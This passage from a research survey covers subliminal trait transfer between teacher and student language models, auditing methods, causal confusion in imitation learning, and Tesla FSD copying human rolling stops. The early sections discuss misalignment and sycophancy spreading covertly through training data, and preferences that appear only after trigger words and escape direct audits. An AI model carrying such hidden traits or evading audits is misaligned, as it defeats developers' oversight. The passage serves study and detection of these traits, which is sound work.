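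SALVE also worked on data that had almost no effect on the student. This is useful because data that doesn't harm one student may still harm another. When Hu and colleagues mixed the teacher's numbers with unrelated ones, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the same concentration at which students began to prefer it.

The search was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a direct change to its internal activations instead of a prompt. In about a third of those runs, the search found a prompt that named the animal but chose a different prompt. With the data selected for misalignment or sycophancy, at least one of three attempts gave a clearly recognisable description of the trait for almost every student model. These are good results for a first detector, but a developer who doesn't already suspect a trait would have to decide which of several recovered prompts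 is right.

If the training data are no longer available, the student's weights may still show what it learned. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to read the traits a student has acquired directly from its LoRA update.

### Auditing the teacher instead of its data

A developer who has access to the teacher can question it about its preferences before using its output. Tang and colleagues' results partly support this check. Among teachers that differed only in how strongly they had been trained to prefer an animal, the preference a teacher expressed strongly predicted how much of it a student picked up from the teacher's numbers.

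The strength of a teacher's preference was a poorer guide to how much of it students acquired when teachers learned the preference from documents and students learned from the teachers' probabilities. Moving the statements about bears from the end of each document to the beginning left the teacher's preference for bears about as strong but substantially reduced transfer. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but reduced transfer. An audit can therefore reveal a teacher's preference without showing how much of it a student will acquire. Tang and colleagues conclude that the teacher's training data should be examined too.

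The student may also acquire something related to the teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on data from teachers with 30 different favourite colours, cities or animals, always using the same base model for both. For every possible answer they measured

gain = average of log (probability after training / probability before)

A teacher that liked emerald could make "green" gain more than "emerald" in the learner's answers. Across 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own in 75.3%, and an answer from the same group, such as a similar colour, did so in 56.4%. The teacher's answer still gained the most in about 25% of cases, compared with about 3% expected by chance among 30 candidates. The measure favours rare answers, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.4% counts for more than one from 20% to 40%, but Zhao and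 Zhong say the pattern persists when they compare final probabilities instead.

An auditor who finds a preference for emerald in the teacher should therefore check the student for a preference for green too. Whether a preference shows up can also depend on the question. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen", their own name, when asked for their favourite animal, but mentioned the teacher's animal when asked for a story or everyday advice.

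Draganov and colleagues audited students after training. Direct questions raised suspicion in every evaluation of a model trained to favour Reagan, compared with 30% for a clean model. An automated auditing tool barely distinguished the two. Direct questions worked much less well when a preference appeared only after certain words in the request, and a teacher with such a conditional preference would probably be just as hard to audit. Even a preference that nobody meant to hide can depend on the prompt. Nief and colleagues' wolf student named wolves in 12.9% of its answers without its default system prompt and in half of them with it, so an auditor who left the prompt out might have passed the model.

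## A driving policy that brakes because the brake light is on

A learner can have exactly the same goal as its demonstrator and still go wrong if it learns to act on something that merely accompanies the demonstrator's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two policies cloned from the same driver. Model A sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Model B sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Only model B drives well, although both models predict the driver's actions accurately.

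Suppose a recorded drive has 1,000 moments. The driver brakes for pedestrians ten times, for 20 moments each, and the brake light shows whether he was braking one moment earlier. The light is on at 200 moments, and he is braking at 190 of them. Suppose also that the camera image is right 95% of the time about whether there is a reason to brake, and that its errors are independent of the light. The table shows the best possible prediction from each set of inputs.

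| Inputs | Correct on held-out recordings | Probability of braking when a pedestrian appears |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 95% | 83% |
| Camera and brake light | 98% | 19% |

The 19% applies when the light is off, as it always is before the car starts to brake. The driver began braking at only 10 of the 800 moments with the light off, so the camera's false alarms, about 40 of them, outnumber the real pedestrians. A policy that takes the more likely action will never brake, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

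Nothing went wrong in training, and 19% is the correct estimate of how often the recorded driver was braking at such moments. But once the policy drives, the light shows the policy's own last action instead of the driver's.

### What an intervention would reveal

De Haan and colleagues draw this as a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The previous situation and the previous action both influence what the learner sees now, including the pedestrian and the light. Only the pedestrian has an arrow to the driver's next action. The light is a nuisance variable. It is correlated with braking because both depend on the previous situation and action, but it doesn't cause the driver to brake.

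An intervention sets a variable from outside, which cuts the arrows that normally lead into it. The notation for it is do(). Suppose a passenger wires the light to a battery and switches it on at random moments:

p(brake | light on) = 190/200 = 95%

p(brake | do(light on)) = 200/1,000 = 20%

The driver ignores the light, so it doesn't change how often he brakes. De Haan and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, a learner that predicts the demonstrator correctly under every intervention must have the right causal graph.

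Recordings alone often aren't enough to determine that graph. In MountainCar, a simulated car that has to climb a hill, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input gave about the demonstrator's action. The two true causes gave 0.38 and 0.71 bits, and the nuisance variable fell between them at 0.65. A standard check measures how much each input adds once the previous state and action are known. All three then added less than 0.03 bits, which would suggest that none of them was a cause. The check fails because the car's position and speed follow from the previous state and action.

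### More information, worse driving

To test for causal confusion, de Haan and colleagues gave learners the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input. They used the control tasks MountainCar and Hopper (a hopping robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, a small symbol on the screen showed the previous action. Learners without this input approached the demonstrator's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Learners with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the extra input lowered the error on held-out demonstrations but also lowered the score in play.

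The demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning to do the same tasks as the learners, so causal confusion doesn't require a difference in objectives.

De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results by Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, one with the car's past positions as input and one without. Lower perplexity means better prediction of held-out demonstrations. The distance has no stated unit.

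| Input | Perplexity | Distance | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with history predicted better than the one without it but drove little more than half as far. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic driving. Causal confusion would produce this pattern, but nobody intervened on the past positions to find out which part of them misled the policy.

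### A bus driver's reasons

The problem is harder when the demonstrator and the learner have different objectives. Suppose a delivery van learns to drive from recordings of a bus. The bus driver pulls in at every bus stop because he has passengers to collect. The camera shows the stops but not his route or his job, so the van treats the stop itself as the reason to pull in and does the same.

A bus stop is not a nuisance variable like the brake light. If the council moved the stop 50 metres, the driver would halt 50 metres further on, so the stop really does cause him to halt. But it does so only because of his job:

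p(halt | bus stop, job = bus) = 1

p(halt | bus stop, job = deliveries) = 0

Every recording comes from the first line, but the van needs the second. So a learner could recover as much of the bus driver's causal graph as the camera can show and still stop in the wrong places.

Recordings of other vehicles would help only if the learner could tell which job each driver was doing. Otherwise, it might rely on a cue that correlates with the job. Bus cameras sit high above the road, for example, so a clone could learn to stop whenever its camera is high, and a tall van would then behave like a bus. This is the same kind of causal confusion as in the brake-light example, but it arises only because the drivers had different jobs. A learner that tries to infer the job from its own earlier actions has a separate problem.

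### Searching for the causes

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to try out different sets of inputs. If there are *n* inputs and each may or may not be a cause, there are 2ⁿ possible sets. The search works as follows:

1. Train one network to imitate the demonstrator while switching off inputs at random, and tell it which ones are off. The network can then act on any set of inputs.
2. Test some of the sets. One way is to run the policy and record its total reward. The other is to ask the demonstrator what he would do in states where the different sets lead to the most disagreement, and compare the answers.
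3. Estimate how much each input helps or hurts, and test the more promising sets more often.
4. Keep the best set.

Step 3 makes the search practical. An Atari image compressed to 30 numbers has over a billion possible sets of inputs, but only 30 separate effects to estimate.

After only tens of trial runs, the learners on MountainCar and Hopper performed nearly as well as those that had never seen the previous action. GAIL, an adversarial method that also practises in its environment, needed about 1,500 runs on Hopper. Trial runs also removed the harm from the extra symbol in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro. The chosen inputs in Pong included the ball and paddles but not the symbol.

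Querying the demonstrator worked less well, improving performance on both control tasks but not in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues attribute the Atari result to agreement with the demonstrator being an imperfect substitute for reward. On the control tasks, querying took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that asks the demonstrator to label the states a learner reaches. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards.

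That difference matters much more at the bus stop. The bus driver would answer every query there by saying he would halt, which would confirm the van's mistake. Trial runs scored by parcels delivered would favour a policy that can't see bus stops, but that policy would still have learned from the bus's halts. If the bus stood at stops for 10% of the moments when the road was clear, a clone that can't see the stops gives halting a probability of 10% on any clear road. It drives on if it always takes the likelier action, but if it samples its actions from these probabilities, it sometimes halts for no visible reason.

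Trial runs need a score for each run and a safe place to fail, and queries need a demonstrator available to answer. Both also need inputs in which causes and nuisances are separate. When de Haan and colleagues replaced MountainCar's inputs with mixtures of the originals, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with queries.

### Removing the previous action

Even without a brake light, a policy can usually tell what the driver just did from two successive camera frames. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that repeats the previous action predicts every moment of the recording correctly except the one when he sets off, but on the road it would wait at the light forever.

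Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. They expect it wherever a demonstrator's actions change slowly and the learner can work out past actions from its inputs. In six simulated robot tasks, they predicted each policy's next action from its previous nine. The imitators' actions were more predictable than the demonstrators' in every task, and in Hopper the prediction error was about an eighth as large. Some policies trained to imitate a running robot never started to move.

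Their remedy trains a second network, the adversary, alongside the policy. The policy first compresses its recent observations into a set of features. The adversary tries to recover the previous action from those features, and training minimises

error in predicting the next action − α × (adversary's error) + λ × (information in the features)

The second term rewards features that hide the previous action, and the last discourages unnecessary detail. But the previous and next actions are usually similar, so hiding everything about the previous action would also hide the next one. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the correct next action. The adversary can then infer whatever the two actions have in common without using the features, so training doesn't push the policy to remove that information from them.

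The learners saw the robots' joint positions but not their speeds. The table gives average total rewards.

| Robot | One frame | Two frames | Two frames with remedy | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2D | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

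A second frame helped on five of the six robots, since a single frame doesn't show speed, but most of the benefit came only after the remedy removed the shortcut. De Haan and colleagues' search did worse than the plain two-frame clone on all four robots where Wen and colleagues could run it, probably because the search didn't separate the inputs cleanly.

The adversarial method needs only recordings, with no further access to the demonstrator or the environment, but the designer has to know in advance that the previous action is the nuisance variable. Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement yet when the learner sees camera images. Their method would also fail to filter out the bus stop, because the stop predicts the next action rather than repeating the previous one.

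### Varying where the demonstrator starts

Another way to expose a nuisance variable is to control how each demonstration begins. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, start the demonstrator in randomly chosen states and then apply two checks to each feature of the image:

- Does some part of the starting state, such as the distance to a pedestrian, affect this feature at the first moment?
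- Does the same part of the starting state affect what the demonstrator does soon afterwards?

If no part of the starting state passes both checks, the method hides the feature from the learner. The starting state is useful because it has no past. Later in a drive, the light and the pedestrian both depend on earlier events, so nearly everything is correlated. At a random start, the pedestrian's distance gives no information about the light, so the method hides the light.

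Pfrommer and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions and with enough recordings, this procedure will not hide a feature that influences the demonstrator. They tested it on a pole balanced on a cart and on a two-jointed arm, with the previous action displayed in a corner of the image. It clearly outperformed ordinary cloning on both. On the cart, it worked almost as well as covering the corner by hand. The gap was larger on the arm, probably because the software did not separate the image cleanly into features.

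The method requires no queries or rewards, but it does require control over the starting state, measurements of that state and a demonstrator willing to start from any state chosen. This rules out recordings of strangers in traffic. The method's guarantee is also a disadvantage for the van, because it correctly keeps the bus stop as one of the causes of the driver's actions: a bus that starts 20 metres from a stop halts sooner than one that starts 200 metres away.

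### Recording what the teacher looks at

A driver who brakes for a pedestrian usually looks at the pedestrian, not the dashboard. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses an eye tracker to record where demonstrators look. It turns the gaze points into a map of the important parts of each image, then penalizes the network when its strongest activations fall elsewhere. The learner doesn't need an eye tracker when it acts.

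The experiments used 15 Atari games with human players, with and without the previous action printed on the screen. Printing the previous action lowered the ordinary clone's score in all 15 games. Gaze training raised scores in the altered games by 27.1% on average, but the benefit varied widely.

| Game | Clone, normal screen | Clone, action printed | With gaze, action printed |
|---|---|---|---|
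| Demon Attack | 734 | 263 | 437 |
| Enduro | 319 | 291 | 307 |
| Frostbite | 1,652 | 991 | 1,602 |
| Q*bert | 8,646 | 3,597 | 5,840 |
| Road Runner | 13,118 | 9,177 | 9,166 |

Gaze improved the driving score in the CARLA simulator by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones, although each result came from a single trained model. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method isn't designed for the copycat problem. Gaze can steer a network away from a symbol in the corner, but a policy can still infer the last action from how the important objects moved between frames.

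A teacher can also point out the relevant objects deliberately. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, consider a robot learning to pick up a cup that always has a bowl next to it. Suppose the bowl is always 10 centimetres to the left. If *c* and *b* are the positions of the cup and bowl, the robot reaches the cup in every demonstration by aiming for

w × c + (1 − w) × (b + 10)

whatever the value of *w*. More demonstrations with the same arrangement can't determine *w*. If *w* is 0.5 and someone moves the bowl 30 centimetres, the robot misses the cup by 15.

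In CIVIL, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter and describes the task aloud while demonstrating it. Software finds those objects and blacks out the rest of each training image. The robot learns its policy from the masked images and the markers' positions. Another network then learns to extract the same features from full images, so the robot can later work without markers or speech.

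Dai and colleagues tested this with ten people, who taught a robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes, participants gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations, or about 9 with markers and speech. Dai and colleagues then trained robots on seven minutes of data from each method. The robot trained with markers and speech succeeded in over 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for the one trained on ordinary demonstrations. The study used only nine test arrangements, and most participants had used robots before, but the difference is large for so little extra effort.

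Gaze and markers both depend on what the teacher is trying to do. A bus driver looks carefully at bus stops, so the van would learn from his gaze that they matter. Markers are more useful here because a teacher who knows that the learner will deliver parcels can leave the stops unmarked. But someone recorded while doing his own job has no reason to mark anything for the learner.

### Newer and larger robot policies

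Causal confusion has persisted as robot policies have grown. *Workspace Models* (2026) lists it, along with copying past actions, among the risks of giving a robot its full history. Current policies commonly predict a chunk of many future actions at once, which seems to reduce the harm because it makes repeating the last action a less successful shortcut.

Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BPP* on a simulated robot that had to type a seven-digit password and needed its history to know how many buttons it had already pressed. They measured how accurately that number could be read from the policy's internal features, both on the demonstrators' runs and on the robot's own. The error was 7.2 times as large on the robot's runs when the policy predicted 10 actions at a time, but only 2.9 times as large when it predicted 50. Predicting 10 at a time also led to much worse performance.

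They then trained the network to report the number of buttons pressed, which is the true cause of the next action. Accuracy improved on the demonstrators' runs, but on the robot's own runs it fell from 86% to 18%, and success at the task fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. The network had apparently learned to count from cues that were present only when a competent demonstrator was typing. A learner trained to identify the right cause can therefore still fail if it relies on cues that are missing when it acts on its own.

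Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations cover too few of the histories a robot can produce, and that changes to the training loss help only on some tasks. Their method replaces the full history with a few important frames, such as those where the robot presses a button. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, picks out these frames. As a result, a robot that fumbles before pressing the button has much the same input as one that presses it immediately. On four real-robot tasks, this gave success rates 70% higher than the best alternative. The method needs no further help from the demonstrator, but someone has to define the important events for each task.

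A robot's own successes and failures can also reveal a misleading cue. Agia had a robot pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each movement appeared more often with a particular background colour. CUPID, which scores demonstrations by their effect on the robot's results, identified horizontal pulls against a white background as harmful. After Agia rebalanced the data, the robot succeeded 84% of the time. A competing method appeared to identify the stacked book as the misleading cue, although the stacked book was the correct basis for choosing a movement.

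Pretraining on large datasets hasn't solved the problem either. *What Matters, When?* (2026) cites evidence that pretrained vision-language-action models, which turn images and written instructions into robot movements, remain sensitive to irrelevant objects. *CofactVLA* (2026) describes how a familiar layout or a prominent object can override the instruction. Its method adds a branch that receives the scene but not the instruction, and estimates what the robot would do without one. It then removes the dominant visual bias before the robot chooses its action.

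The bus driver's problem recurs here, but the learner could in principle avoid it because the instruction specifies its job. If everyone recorded in a certain kitchen was fetching cups, the robot can predict the movement from the kitchen as accurately as from the instruction. It may then fetch a cup when its user asks for a plate.

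## A model that treats its own guess as an expert's choice

A driving model that hasn't been told its job might infer it from the trip so far. In recordings of buses and delivery vans, a driver who has already stopped at three bus stops is almost certainly driving a bus. A model that remembers the whole trip can learn this, and the inference is sound while someone else is driving. But when the model drives, it may stop at one bus stop by chance, treat that as evidence that it is driving a bus, and continue as a bus would.

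Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain the error with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is in each box equally often. An expert knows where it is and always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize:

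P(prize | expert opens box 1) = 1

To imitate the expert, the model also opens each box half the time. Suppose it picks box 1. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty. But it chose without knowing where the prize was, so the correct prediction is

P(prize | model opens box 1) = 0.5

Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a self-delusion.

### Adopting a goal by chance

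The hidden fact can also be what the demonstrator wants. Suppose half the demonstrators seek A and half seek B, each moves towards its own goal with probability 0.9, and the recordings don't show who wanted what. After a demonstrator moves once towards A, the probability that A is its goal is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

After two moves towards A, the probability of A is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.988. A learner that applies the same calculation to its own moves also reaches 0.988 after moving towards A twice.

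| Learner's moves so far | Its belief in goal A | Chance that it moves towards A next | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One towards A | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Two towards A | 0.988 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

The learner chooses its first move at random, but by the third move it is acting almost exactly like a demonstrator who wants A. On another trip, it might have pursued B instead.

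Mistaking its own guess for an expert's choice can help a model. On the street with a goal at each end, a clone with a memory would treat its first step as evidence of where it was headed and keep going that way, earning 0.174 on each objective, compared with 0.009 for the wandering clone. The mistake does harm when only one goal is right for the learner and its surroundings give hints about which one.

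Suppose a hint follows every move, both in the recordings and on the learner's own trips. The hint indicates whether the move was towards the right goal, and it is correct 60% of the time. The learner starts with even odds on A and moves towards A twice, and both hints are negative. Each move multiplies the learner's odds on A by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and each negative hint multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. The odds are now 36 to 1, so the learner is 97% sure of A. From the hints alone, the probability of A would be 31%.

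### Counting only what the action reveals

The correction is to leave out the factor of 9. Let θ be the hidden fact, *a* the learner's action and *o* what it observes afterwards. The two ways of updating a belief are

- treating the action as an expert's: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- treating the action as the learner's own: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) is the probability that an expert who knew θ would have chosen *a*. It drops out of the second line because the learner's action is an intervention, like wiring the brake light to a battery. The learner can still use the result of its action. If it opens box 1 and finds a frog, it knows the prize is in box 2.

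Ortega and colleagues compared the two rules on a game with five levers. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The best lever pays out on 75% of pulls and the others on 25%. Under the first rule, when the learner pulls a lever, the odds that it is the best one, relative to any other lever, are multiplied by 6. A failure to pay only divides those odds by 3, so the learner becomes more confident in a lever even when pulling it pays nothing.

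In one run of 20 rounds under the first rule, the learner pulled the same wrong lever 19 times, although that lever paid out only five times. In another run it favoured a different wrong lever, and in a third it settled on the best one. In all three runs under the second rule, the learner was mostly pulling the best lever by the end. Three runs under each rule only illustrate the difference, which follows from the arithmetic.

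Ordinary training is good enough when the learner's observations reveal the hidden fact clearly. If the boxes were made of glass, for example, the learner would see the prize before choosing, and its own choice would add no information. Weaker evidence can also be enough if it keeps arriving. In the example with goals A and B, hints that are right more than 90% of the time are more reliable than the demonstrators' moves, so they eventually outweigh a wrong early guess. Below 90%, the learner may never correct that guess.

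Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, found similarly sharp thresholds when they varied how reliable the experts and the feedback were in the five-lever game. On the wrong side of a threshold, a learner using the first rule kept pulling whichever lever it had tried first, so it chose correctly in only one run in five, even after 2,000 steps. The second rule matched the experts wherever the feedback contained any information. Less reliable experts made the first rule safer, because a learner that imitates them treats its own moves as weaker evidence of which lever is correct.

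The correction can't supply a goal that nothing in the world reveals. If θ is only a driver's private destination, the learner can't work out which destination it should have by watching the road. Its corrected belief stays at 0.5, and on the street it goes back to wandering unless someone gives it a destination.

### An expert who corrects the learner

A trained network predicts the next action from the whole history, so an engineer can't simply delete one factor from its calculation. Ortega and colleagues propose changing what the network sees in training:

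1. The learner predicts the expert's next action, then samples its own action from that prediction.
2. An expert who knows the hidden fact reveals what he would have done.
3. Training raises the probability that the learner gave to the expert's answer.
4. Only the learner's own action goes into the history, and the trip continues from there.

After the learner's own first move towards A, the experts still recommend A and B equally often. The best prediction therefore stays at 0.5, and the network learns that its own moves give no information about the goal.

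DAgger queries a demonstrator in much the same way, but its original purpose was to deal with distribution shift, and its corrections help less with that as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. Ortega and colleagues point out that when a fact is hidden from the learner, the corrections are necessary no matter how good the network is or how much data it has.

Recordings can't replace the expert here. If the recorded expert opened box 1 and the learner opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording that starts with box 2 doesn't work, because the prize may have been in a different place in that recording. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

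Swamy and colleagues proved that learners trained on their own behaviour can eventually match the expert's average reward, provided that the history reveals the hidden fact and early mistakes are recoverable. This training requires either an expert to query or an environment to practise in. For cloning, their bound adds up the errors from the whole trip, and in some tasks early mistakes do that much damage. They also tested two simulated running robots that had to reach a target speed known to the expert. Giving a clone the last five steps of history made it perform worse on average, while DAgger showed no sharp decline.

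These results suggest another reason for the copycat behaviour that Wen and colleagues tried to remove. A policy may repeat its last action because, if an expert had chosen that action, it would have been good evidence of what the expert knew. Swamy and colleagues doubt that methods that use only recordings, as Wen and colleagues' does, can have strong guarantees against this.

### Inferring the fact from how the world responds

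Often no expert is available to give corrections. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who slow down because they heard a forecast of ice. A self-driving car without the forecast might infer from its own high speed that there is no ice.

Their method lets the learner practise in its environment without an expert:

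1. The learner acts, and a second network learns to infer the hidden fact from how the environment responds. The learner doesn't know the fact, so its choice of actions contains no clue for this network to pick up.
2. The second network estimates the hidden fact behind each expert recording.
3. The learner clones the expert's actions, with this estimate as an extra input.
4. When it acts on its own, the learner updates its estimate after every step and follows the matching expert behaviour.

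Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues tested this on a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, and on two simulated robots with a hidden target speed or location. The method clearly outperformed cloning on all three. It matched DAgger on two and came close on the third, a four-legged robot that often set off in the wrong direction. GAIL should also work in theory, but it beat cloning only on the lander and did worse on both robots.

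The method assumes that the hidden fact stays the same throughout a trip, but a road may be icy for only one stretch. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) extends the theory to facts that change along the way, and treats both the fixed-fact setting and Swamy and colleagues' setting as special cases.

A more serious limit when demonstrators have their own objectives is that the learner can infer a hidden fact only if it affects what the learner observes. Ice changes how a car responds to the brakes, but a stranger's destination has no effect on how the learner's car responds. The two robots could learn their hidden targets only because they received a noisy signal of whether they were too slow or how far away the goal was.

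### What an expert never needs to show

Even a learner with correct beliefs may copy the wrong behaviour, because experts who already know a fact never demonstrate how to find it out. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, describe people who pick fruit and judge by touch whether it is ripe. A robot without a sense of touch should turn the fruit round to see the other side, but nobody in the recordings it learns from does this. The imitation gap is this mismatch between what the expert and the learner can observe.

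The main example has two doors, one with gold behind it (a reward of 10) and one with a tiger (−100). Listening at the doors gives a reward of −1 and, in the simplest version, always reveals where the tiger is. The expert already knows, so it opens the door to the gold without listening. An imitator opens a door at random, which earns −45 on average if we ignore discounting, while an agent that listens first earns 9. Correcting the imitator's beliefs would not make it less likely to meet the tiger, since it would still open the first door at random.

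Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues first infer a reward function from the demonstrations, taking into account what each expert knew. A designer then specifies which states the learner may explore and sets their reward to *k* times the highest possible reward. Finally, the learner finds the policy that earns the most reward on average, given its uncertainty about which situation it is in.

The value of *k* determines how cautious the learner is. In the tiger problem, raising *k* towards 1 made it listen longer and find the gold more often, but at *k* = 1 it never stopped listening. In a larger maze, the learner chose its first door at random when it had only the reward inferred from the experts. With a suitable *k*, it did about as well as a learner trained on a handwritten reward.

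This method deals convincingly with missing knowledge, although the experiments gave the learner the exact formula for updating its beliefs and a list of states where it could explore. It doesn't deal with conflicting goals, because it assumes that every expert is pursuing the same reward. If some experts wanted to see the tiger, the learner would need to know which ones.

### Do language models make this mistake?

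Writers usually know things they don't state, so a language model learns to treat their confident statements as evidence. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once the name is in the model's context, it looks like it came from someone who knew who had written the paper, so the model may repeat it with growing confidence.

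A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, made this error in an experiment with a 15-switch padlock. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five changed at random. The experts in the training data always knew the full code, so the model learned to expect the lock to open once it had set the last switches. Further training on the model's own games, with failures marked as failures, reduced the gap between this expectation and the truth from 1.39 to 0.18, measured as a KL divergence. The model now judged its guesses more realistically, but its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

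Training the model on its own output helped because the model received feedback on whether the lock had really opened. Ortega and colleagues warn that adding a model's text to its training data without such feedback would only confirm its delusions.

Douglas and colleagues also describe a related error about the learner's future moves. In a game of three rounds, playing diamonds every time wins for certain, playing hearts first wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. A model trained on random players and asked to play like a winner starts with hearts two-thirds of the time, because most random players who start with diamonds play hearts later and lose. The model would win if it started with diamonds, because it would then always play diamonds in the other two rounds. Repeatedly retraining the model on its own winning games raises the chance that it starts with diamonds from 1/3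 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested full-scale language models directly for the error in the two-box example. The closest evidence is in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), where models answered a question and then received advice. They changed their first answer 17.2% of the time when that answer was visible to them and 33.2% of the time when it was hidden. This difference could arise because the models treated their own answer as an informed person's, or because they generally tend to stay consistent.

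*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that in longer tasks, a model's earlier errors made further errors more likely. Showing the model only its most recent turns reduced the effect, while asking it to check its work didn't fully remove it. The model may be inferring from its mistakes that the writer is careless, much as it infers a different hidden fact when it treats its own guess as an expert's choice. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the effect as independent of model size but absent when models reason before answering.

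Tests with levers give mixed evidence. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that some models favour whichever action appears most often in their context, as the first updating rule would predict. The larger Gemma2 27B avoided this but settled too early on the best of the few actions it had tried. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek nearly always started with the first of two equally good options, and early wins made them more likely to stay with it. The models may draw too strong a conclusion from those wins, but learning from them is not a delusion.

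A more direct test would show a model the same opening move twice, labelled once as an informed expert's and once as the model's own random guess. A model that treats its own guess as an expert's choice would be equally confident both times.

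## Driving policies learned from people who break traffic rules

A driver who rolls through a stop sign knows the rule and breaks it to save time. A learner that imitates him would learn to do the same, even if it knew everything he knows and drew no false conclusions from its own actions. Like the driver paid by the parcel, he wants everything the learner should want, but he also wants to finish early. Speeding and following too closely save him time too.

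Much of the harm from rolling through stop signs falls on other people, and recordings of driving rarely show it. Suppose rolling through a stop sign causes a crash one time in a million. A dataset with 100,000 rolls would have only about a 10% chance of containing such a crash, so rolling would probably look quick and harmless. But if a fleet of a million cars copied the habit, and each rolled through ten stop signs a day, they would cause an average of ten crashes a day.

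### Tesla and the stop sign

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. Tesla trains it on video from its customers' cars. In August 2023, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, livestreamed a drive with the then-unreleased version 12. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports his claim that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ code and version 12 had almost none of it. Version 12 had no code for stopping at stop signs and learned to do so from video of human drivers.

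At one stop sign, the car slowed down but drove over the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's Autopilot software team, cited Tesla data showing that only 0.5% of humans actually stop at stop signs. Musk said that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted. If so, Tesla had found that it couldn't rely on its drivers' example to teach the rule. The car's failure to stop is weaker evidence of this problem, because an unfinished system can miss a stop for many reasons. On the same drive, Musk had to intervene when the car almost ran a red light.

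The 0.5% figure is also ambiguous. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* gives it as the share of drivers who stop completely at *all* stop signs. If every driver passes 20 signs and stops at each with the same independent probability *p*, and 0.5% of drivers stop at all 20, then p²⁰ = 0.005 and *p* is about 77%. Most of the recorded encounters could then be proper stops, and a clone would usually stop too, whereas under Kothari's version the recordings contain almost no stops to copy.

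Customers later began receiving version 12, which Tesla described as "a single end-to-end neural network trained on millions of video clips" (quoted in Chen, *Tesla's New FSD Beta Is a Make-or-Break Bet on AI*). Fortune (2024) called it the first version to replace the C++ driving commands entirely, but Fortune (2025) reports that city driving switched earlier in 2024 and that the system became fully end-to-end at the end of September.

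Tesla's "rolling stop" recall came before all of this and concerned a programmed feature. Tesla described the feature in a filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). A software release in October 2020 let cars pass through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph if

- the owner had enabled the function
- the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby
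- visibility was sufficient
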